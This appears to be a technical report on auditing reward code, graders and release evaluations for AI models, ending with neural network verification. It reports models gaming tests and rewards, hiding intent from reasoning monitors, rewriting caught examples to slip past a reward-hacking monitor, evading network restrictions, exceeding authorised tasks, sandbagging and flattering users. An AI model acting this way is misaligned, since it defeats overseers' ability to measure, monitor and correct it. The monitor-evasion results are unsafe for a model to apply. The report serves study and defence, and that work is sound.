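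Those rates include differences that may not matter. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers them to 8.2% and 21.8%. Comparing with the real fix also removed false alarms, because when the attacker could not see that fix, 31% of its supposed cheats were the correct solution. The rate also depends heavily on the collection of tasks. Single attacks broke 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, while an attacker that could work in many steps broke none of 61 science tasks.

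Repairs to the tests need the same check. When a model wrote new tests to block the cheats, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the real fix, so adding them would have penalized correct solutions. The model calls for all the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36, so skipping this step is hard to justify.

### When a model does the grading

No test program can score an essay or a polite reply, so teams often use a model as the grader. The usual check is to have people score a sample of answers and compare. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

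$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In Rajan's study, two models reviewed 169 suspicious patches. The first called 60 wrong, the second called 88 wrong, and 56 of these were the same patches. They agreed on 133 of the 169, or 78.7%. Chance alone would produce

$$\frac{60}{169}\cdot\frac{88}{169}+\frac{109}{169}\cdot\frac{81}{169}\approx0.494$$

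so kappa is 0.58, which is moderate. No person labelled any of these patches, and two models can share a blind spot, so the figure doesn't show that either reviewer was right.

Even excellent agreement with people on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a grader will be reliable during training, because training pushes the model toward answers that the grader overrates. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, reports that during reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex strings of code, which the grading model marked as correct. Adding a style check stopped this. A team should therefore repeat the comparison with people during training, using answers from the current model that the grader scored highly.

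The Gaia2 team also tested its grader on altered copies of known correct solutions, some still correct and others made incorrect. For example, if the task is to invite someone to a meeting on Tuesday, a differently worded invitation should pass, but an invitation for Wednesday should fail. These tests are automated, so developers can rerun them after every change to the grader.

When a program can settle a question, using it is safer than asking a grading model. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would block a cheat. Running the tests could check 61 of the model's "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong. Only one of seven tasks that the model reported as repaired had actually been repaired.

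### Reading the attempts that scored well

Some cheats appear only during training, so teams also examine the outputs that earned a high reward. Rajan did this for the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model trained on 5,016 attempts that had all passed their tests. He ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix. In 169 of them (19.4%), the result differed in a case that the bug report describes, and a model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed harmlessly, such as in the order of results. One wrong patch recognised the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a table.

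Leading developers have far too many training episodes for people to read. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model summarise several hundred thousand episodes and rate how surprising each was, and researchers read a selection. They found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that shortened its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had reviewed the environments before training and fixed many faults, but missed some.

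Monitors that look for reward hacking also need testing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes testing a key part of the company's monitoring system on realistic examples of reward hacking. The system flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as severe problems. It was unreliable on cheats that resemble ordinary work, such as completing only the part of a task that the grader will look at, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it. Mythos Preview then rewrote examples that the monitor had caught. None fell below the threshold for a severe problem after a single rewrite, but about 40% did when Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor.

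### How a reward spread goblins

Sometimes every rewarded answer is acceptable and the fault appears only across thousands of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that began with GPT-5.1, after whose launch the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A few months later, staff noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere:

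$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx78$$

OpenAI then had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. A reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The developers had applied this reward only to Nerdy conversations, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in other conversations. Training can carry a habit from one setting to another, and answers containing the habit had also entered the examples used for later fine-tuning.

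OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress it.

The comparison that exposed the reward needs only a batch of scored answers, so a team could run it before training. It is hard to know which words or habits to compare, and a search over 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 500 by chance. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but a reward could favour flattery or false confidence in the same way, and users would find those harder to spot.

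### How chains of thought reached the reward at Anthropic

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It is part of yᵢ in the formula above, so training always reinforces reasoning that comes before a high reward. If the grader sees only the actions and the answer, making the reasoning look innocent does not increase the model's reward. If the grader also sees the reasoning, a model that writes "I'll delete the tests" may lose reward. It can avoid the loss by leaving the tests alone or by deleting them without mentioning the plan.

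OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports experiments in which penalising bad thoughts left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. Losing the ability to detect intent in a model's reasoning would be serious, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone.

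Anthropic's practice was therefore to keep chains of thought out of training rewards, as it restated in a December 2025 correction to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (Anthropic (2025)). Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The code sometimes passed them to preference models, which score answers by how good people would find them. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for either.

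*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes earlier cases. A separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's chains of thought had also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood speculates that many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks to set up.

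Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and it did just as well, so the original wording did not contain a hidden code. The results of SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a secret side task while a monitor reads its work, are less reassuring. The model succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic also found a few training episodes in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was considering how the grader would score it, though its written reasoning didn't mention this.

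None of this isolates the effect of the error, which would require training a second copy of the model without it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly because they sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely much on reading its chains of thought.

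### OpenAI's case and the dispute over harm

OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that grading models had seen chains of thought there too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account, which OpenAI shared before publishing.

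OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that could not. A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training and did not change when OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error. OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in several experiments, and the properties it measured did not change much. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

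Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error raised. It still objects that the measurements could miss a small but important effect. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison cannot rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

Redwood gives an example. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all episodes involved is

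$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way, and the monitoring score would not move. Fifteen in a million sounds negligible, but OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it did. If the run involved 10 trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the affected episodes would contain about 150 million. The deliberate experiments don't settle the question either, because a rare admission might disappear much faster than the traits they measured.

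OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood puts the chance that the error suppressed signs of bad goals at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects a monitor reading the reasoning would usually still catch a harmful action. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

Reasoning can become less informative even without accidental grading. Training on an older model's text can pass on its habits, and training pressure on the answers can also affect the reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this model, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out why a model has become harder to monitor, developers first have to rule out errors in their reward code.

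### How many episodes to inspect

The simplest audit is to read exactly what the grader received in a random sample of episodes. If a fault affects a share p of all episodes, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one affected episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that a sample of 100 includes it | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger error | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
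| OpenAI's error in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row is optimistic, because the true share was below 0.01%. All the rows depend on the reader recognising the fault. Redwood Research points out that 100 samples would probably have exposed the 8% error, but only to a reader who knew that chains of thought should not be there.

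Reading 30,000 episodes is impractical, but a team can find this kind of fault by reading fewer episodes if it samples from each environment instead of sampling at random. Whether reward code has access to the reasoning depends on the environment's code, so the error usually affects all of an environment's episodes or none. Suppose a team has 3,000 environments, one of which is faulty and supplies one episode in 10,000. If the team reads one episode from each environment, it will find the fault after at most 3,000 readings. If the fault appears in only half of that environment's episodes, reading five from each environment gives a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding it. Environments that share reward code can share a sample, which reduces the work further.

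A random sample is still useful for estimating how much of training a known fault affected. Redwood adds that the end of training deserves extra attention because it can influence the final model more.

### Changing only the chain of thought

Redwood Research also proposes an automated test, in which a program alters the chain of thought in a finished episode, leaves everything else unchanged, and recalculates the reward. If the reward code is deterministic, any difference between the two rewards proves that the chain of thought affected the calculation. A team can run the test on every environment and repeat it whenever the code changes. Chip designers use a related method to trace forbidden flows of information through circuits.

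Grading models complicate matters, because they may give different scores to the same text. The team then has to grade each version many times and compare the averages. If single scores vary with a standard deviation σ, detecting an average shift of δ with 80% probability takes about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

gradings of each version. On a ten-point scale where scores typically vary by one point, 16 gradings would reveal a shift of a full point, and 1,600 a shift of a tenth. One of Redwood's scenarios for OpenAI is a grader that lowers its score by one point in 1% of cases. The average shift is then a hundredth of a point, and detecting it would take 160,000 gradings of each version.

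A team can avoid the noise by checking the grader's inputs instead of its scores. The team places a random string in the chain of thought and searches for it in everything the grader receives, much as benchmark writers use canary strings. A single match shows that the reasoning reaches the grader, even if the effect on the score would be tiny. The search would miss code that passes on only a summary of the reasoning or its length, so it makes sense to run the reward comparison too. Both tests can run on invented episodes before training starts, but the episodes should vary because some code may read the reasoning only when an answer is missing or too long.

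### Measuring how often models cheat

How often a finished model cheats gives some indication of whether its training environments rewarded cheating. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Moonshot and others had rates of 10% or more.

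Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent chances and cheated on 0.8% of them on average, the audit formula would put the probability of at least one cheat at 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%.

Other benchmarks give quite different rates of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though newer models have since replaced all those it tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such rates. A fair comparison would have to account for whether the model could see the tests, how many times it ran, who decided what counted as cheating, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. The survey finds comparisons within one model family more suggestive. On *Reward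 Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, against 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning.

Deciding what counts as cheating is easier if designers build in a specific way to cheat. Anthropic gives models deliberately impossible tasks, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. A model should report the problem, but some write the missing email themselves and forward that. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to existing text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and records whether the model opens it, so no person or grading model has to interpret the attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line tasks. These tests detect only the use of planted loopholes, so they can miss other cheating, such as deleting failing tests.

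## Checking the evaluations used to approve a release

A developer decides whether to release a model largely from test scores, so the team has to check that the tests measure accurately before relying on them. A score can mislead because the answer key is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, the software around the model limits what it can do, or the team ran too few trials. Even an accurate score can lead to a bad decision if no test covered a problem that users later run into.

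### Wrong answer keys

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Someone who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%, and a model that scored 95% would have to reproduce some of the errors. The sample is small and contains only questions that need several steps of reasoning. The true error rate for such questions could be from about 10% to 25%, and the rate may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

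Experts can read 99 questions, but MMLU has 14,000 in 57 subjects. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the past results of many models to find the questions most worth reading. They start from the usual assumption that a model's total score sums up its ability. If it does, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a formula from the theory of school examinations:

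$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance of success on every question rises with ability, so models that answer one question correctly should tend to do better on any other. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, something other than ability probably determines the result.

Truong and colleagues applied this test to nine benchmarks, and experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. That figure measures how well the method finds faulty questions, and their share of a whole benchmark is much lower. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and an expert using the method found 16 more, for a total of about 10%.

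Some benchmark faults reward the wrong behaviour. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses slang to ask for a negative portrayal of a South Asian woman, whom it calls a "bird". Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird got better safety scores. Another fault left a Thai exam question without a correct option, because scanning software had turned a seven into a three.

A few faulty questions can greatly change how models rank on a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second among the models compared on GSM8K after reviewers corrected the benchmark. Strong models answer almost all of the sound questions correctly, so the faulty ones largely determine their order.

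Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a developer rarely has for a private test of dangerous capabilities. The method can also flag a good question that requires a different skill from the others. A team with a new private test therefore still has to pay experts to check the answers.

### Graders that reject correct answers

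On one GSM8K problem, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions, and people then checked its judgements. About 30 questions had problems, about 28 of them because of the grading. Another team using the same questions with a better grader would get higher scores.

As with graders used in training, a team can test the grading program on answers known to be correct or incorrect, including correct answers in several formats. The team should do this before anyone sees the new model's score, because people are more likely to look for grading errors when a score disappoints them.

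Agents, which work through a task in many steps, are harder to grade. In the audits described in the previous section, some tests rejected correct solutions and others let models cheat. Wrong rejections lower the overall score and cheating can raise it, so the score can look reasonable even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

### How much the harness matters

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model test tasks and scores the results. It also controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, shows how much these settings matter.

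ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results from November 2026:

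| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098 | 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, about $5,500 | 98.2%, about $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, about $24,200 | 100%, about $4,100 |

The two GPT-6.2 models score 15.4 points apart on the standard harness but only 1.8 points apart on the adapted one. The harness also changes how much scores depend on the amount of reasoning allowed. When testers varied that amount, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one.

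Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and 99.95% for GPT-6, released in September, in the same column without naming the harness. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.6 score came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. On that same harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its reasoning.

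ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its maker provides. For a release decision, the right harness depends on what the team wants to show. To show that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the team should use the strongest set-up an attacker could build, because a weak harness would make the model look safer than it is. To show that a product works reliably, the team should test it with the software that customers will use.

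Two models' scores on the same benchmark may cover different tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had taken over. Suppose Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks. Depending on how the other nine were scored, its result on all 122 could be anywhere from 46.3% to 53.7%, and Astra's lead could be from 1.8 to 9.2 points.

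### One success and consistent success

Most benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, but users often need it to succeed every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of k successes in a row is $p^k$. When p is 97%, the chance of four in a row is 88.5%, and the chance of 100 in a row is under 5%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they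 were usually able to do the tasks, but not reliably.

Across the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Two models with similar single-try scores can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

These figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The benchmark therefore contains more difficult cases than everyday use would. Models can still be inconsistent on more ordinary work. In a test that asks models to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK.

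### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 independent tasks, a score of 80%. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

This formula works only if the tasks are independent. If the 500 tasks were 125 groups of four near-copies, and a model always passed or failed a whole group, the team would have only 125 independent results and a margin of 7 points. Repeating each task reduces the noise from run to run but doesn't make the tasks more representative. The margin also doesn't account for faults in the answer key and the grader, which stay the same however many times the team runs the test.

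When two models take the same test, comparing their results task by task is more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose a new model scores 84% on a 500-task test and the old one scores 80%. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 4-point difference a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the new model may be no better. But if the models disagree on only 50 tasks, and the new one passes 35 of those while the old one passes the other 15, comparing task by task reduces the margin to about 2.7 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

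Rare failures need a different calculation, which leads to the 3/n limit used earlier for samples of documents. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

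A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, it needs 3 million trials without a failure.

Such low rates matter because so many people use these models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. If each user made just one request a week, a failure rate of one in 2,000, which 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out, would mean 250,000 failures a week, and a rate of one in a million would still mean 500.

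The 3/n rule assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it notices only 90% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 3.3/n. The test cases must also resemble real use. Teams often concentrate on situations where they expect trouble. This finds more failures per trial, but the resulting failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests. A mathematical proof covering every input would need no trials.

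### Choosing a release threshold

Chance affects whether a model meets a release threshold. Suppose a model must solve at least 80% of 500 tasks to be released. A model whose true success rate is 78% would pass about 15% of the time. If the team tests five such versions and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is more than half, provided their results are independent.

The team can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 80%, which takes a score of about 83.3%. It can also keep a separate set of tasks for the final decision, so that it doesn't approve a version using the same tasks developers used to choose it. For harmful behaviour, the threshold should be an upper limit on the failure rate, because a requirement of "no failures observed" is easiest to meet by running fewer trials.

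A team should set the threshold before seeing the results and decide which tests can block a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that failed mainly because the company had no such rule. Before an update, the company ran benchmarks, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress.

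### The sycophancy release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The benchmarks had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so managers had to weigh the good benchmark and A/B results against the testers' unease. They gave the results more weight and released the new version.

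A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged was likely to score well. The experts' impressions were less precise but came from a more independent source.

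By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and the A/B results are good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

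Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because of its behaviour in tests. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems described the decision as a trade-off in which the model did not quite meet the bar. The decision is better evidence than the promises of 2025 that behaviour can now block a release, but outsiders still cannot check a bar that depends on judgement.

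### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often work out that they are being tested. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests with a probability of 99.72%. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. The two figures aren't comparable, because the tests and the ways of measuring awareness differ. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

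Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. A model that knows it is taking an arithmetic test will probably give the same answers, but one that knows testers are watching for deception may behave better than usual. In the worst case, the recognised tests provide no evidence about ordinary behaviour. If a model recognises a share r of n tests and none of them shows a failure, only n(1 − r) tests count, and the limit on the failure rate becomes

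$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With 3,000 clean tests and a recognition rate of 41.1%, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. At a recognition rate of 99.72%, only about eight tests go unrecognised and therefore count, and eight clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 30%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few tests.) The true rate could be far lower, because a model may recognise every test and still behave the same way elsewhere, but the test results alone can't show whether it does.

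A count of the tests a model recognised as tests may also be too low, because it often depends on the model mentioning the test in its reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

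A model that recognizes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. One blogger suspects sandbagging, but the two groups ran different tests, which could also explain the disagreement.

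Making tests resemble real use can make them harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation recreates the conditions in which people use a model, and Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised these tests much less often. OpenAI also compared the simulation's predictions with what happened after release, a direct check that most evaluations lack. The predictions were close for most kinds of misbehaviour. They were wrong by a factor of ten or more only for "Calculator Hacking", a form of reward hacking by GPT-5.4.

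## Proving properties of the trained network

Unlike a test, a proof about a trained model can cover every input in a region. The verifier works from the model's weights, so there is also no test for the model to detect.

TrainVerify and Scalify check only the program that trains the model, so their proofs would still hold if the model learned to lie. A proof about the trained network starts from the finished weights, wherever they came from, and establishes which outputs the network can produce.

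### What a verifier tries to prove

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of the problem. Let f be the network, X a region of inputs and S a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that

$$f(x)\in S\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

The most common example is local robustness. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each colour value, and S contains the outputs that give the correct label. A proof means that no change within that limit, accidental or malicious, can alter the label.

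The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside S. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it would always reach an answer given unlimited time.

### Bounding the output of a tiny network

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

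$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-x_1$$

We want to prove that y never exceeds 0.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. The other term, −x₁, lies between −1 and 0. Adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 1. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method does not account for both terms depending on x₁. The ReLU term reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1, and −x₁ reaches 0 only when x₁ is 0, so the two maximums cannot occur together.

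Linear relaxation keeps that connection by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. ReLU is not a straight line, so the verifier replaces it with a line that lies on or above it. If the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$$

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2, and

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}-x_1=\frac{1-x_1-x_2}{2}\le\frac12$$

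Part of x₁ has cancelled, which halves the bound, but the property is still unproved.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases that are easier to bound. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so y = x₁ − x₂ − x₁ = −x₂. If x₂ is larger, the ReLU returns 0, so y = −x₁. Neither −x₂ nor −x₁ can be above 0, and the two cases cover every input, so the bound of 0 holds. It is also exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 0.

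The split works here because the verifier kept the formulas. With intervals alone, the first case would still give an upper bound of 1. Cutting the inputs into small squares would tighten that bound, but even 10,000 squares would only bring it down to 0.01.

Every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can require a split, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. Verifiers slow this growth by recomputing the bounds after each split and dropping any case that is already proved, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains. A split doesn't automatically tighten the bounds on other neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how a method called β-CROWN builds the condition behind each split into the bound calculation. No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found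 an efficient general solution to any NP-complete problem.

### What the tools could solve in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the time limits for one set of problems usually add up to six hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, using a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its results varied widely between sets:

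| Problem set | Weights in each network | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
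| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

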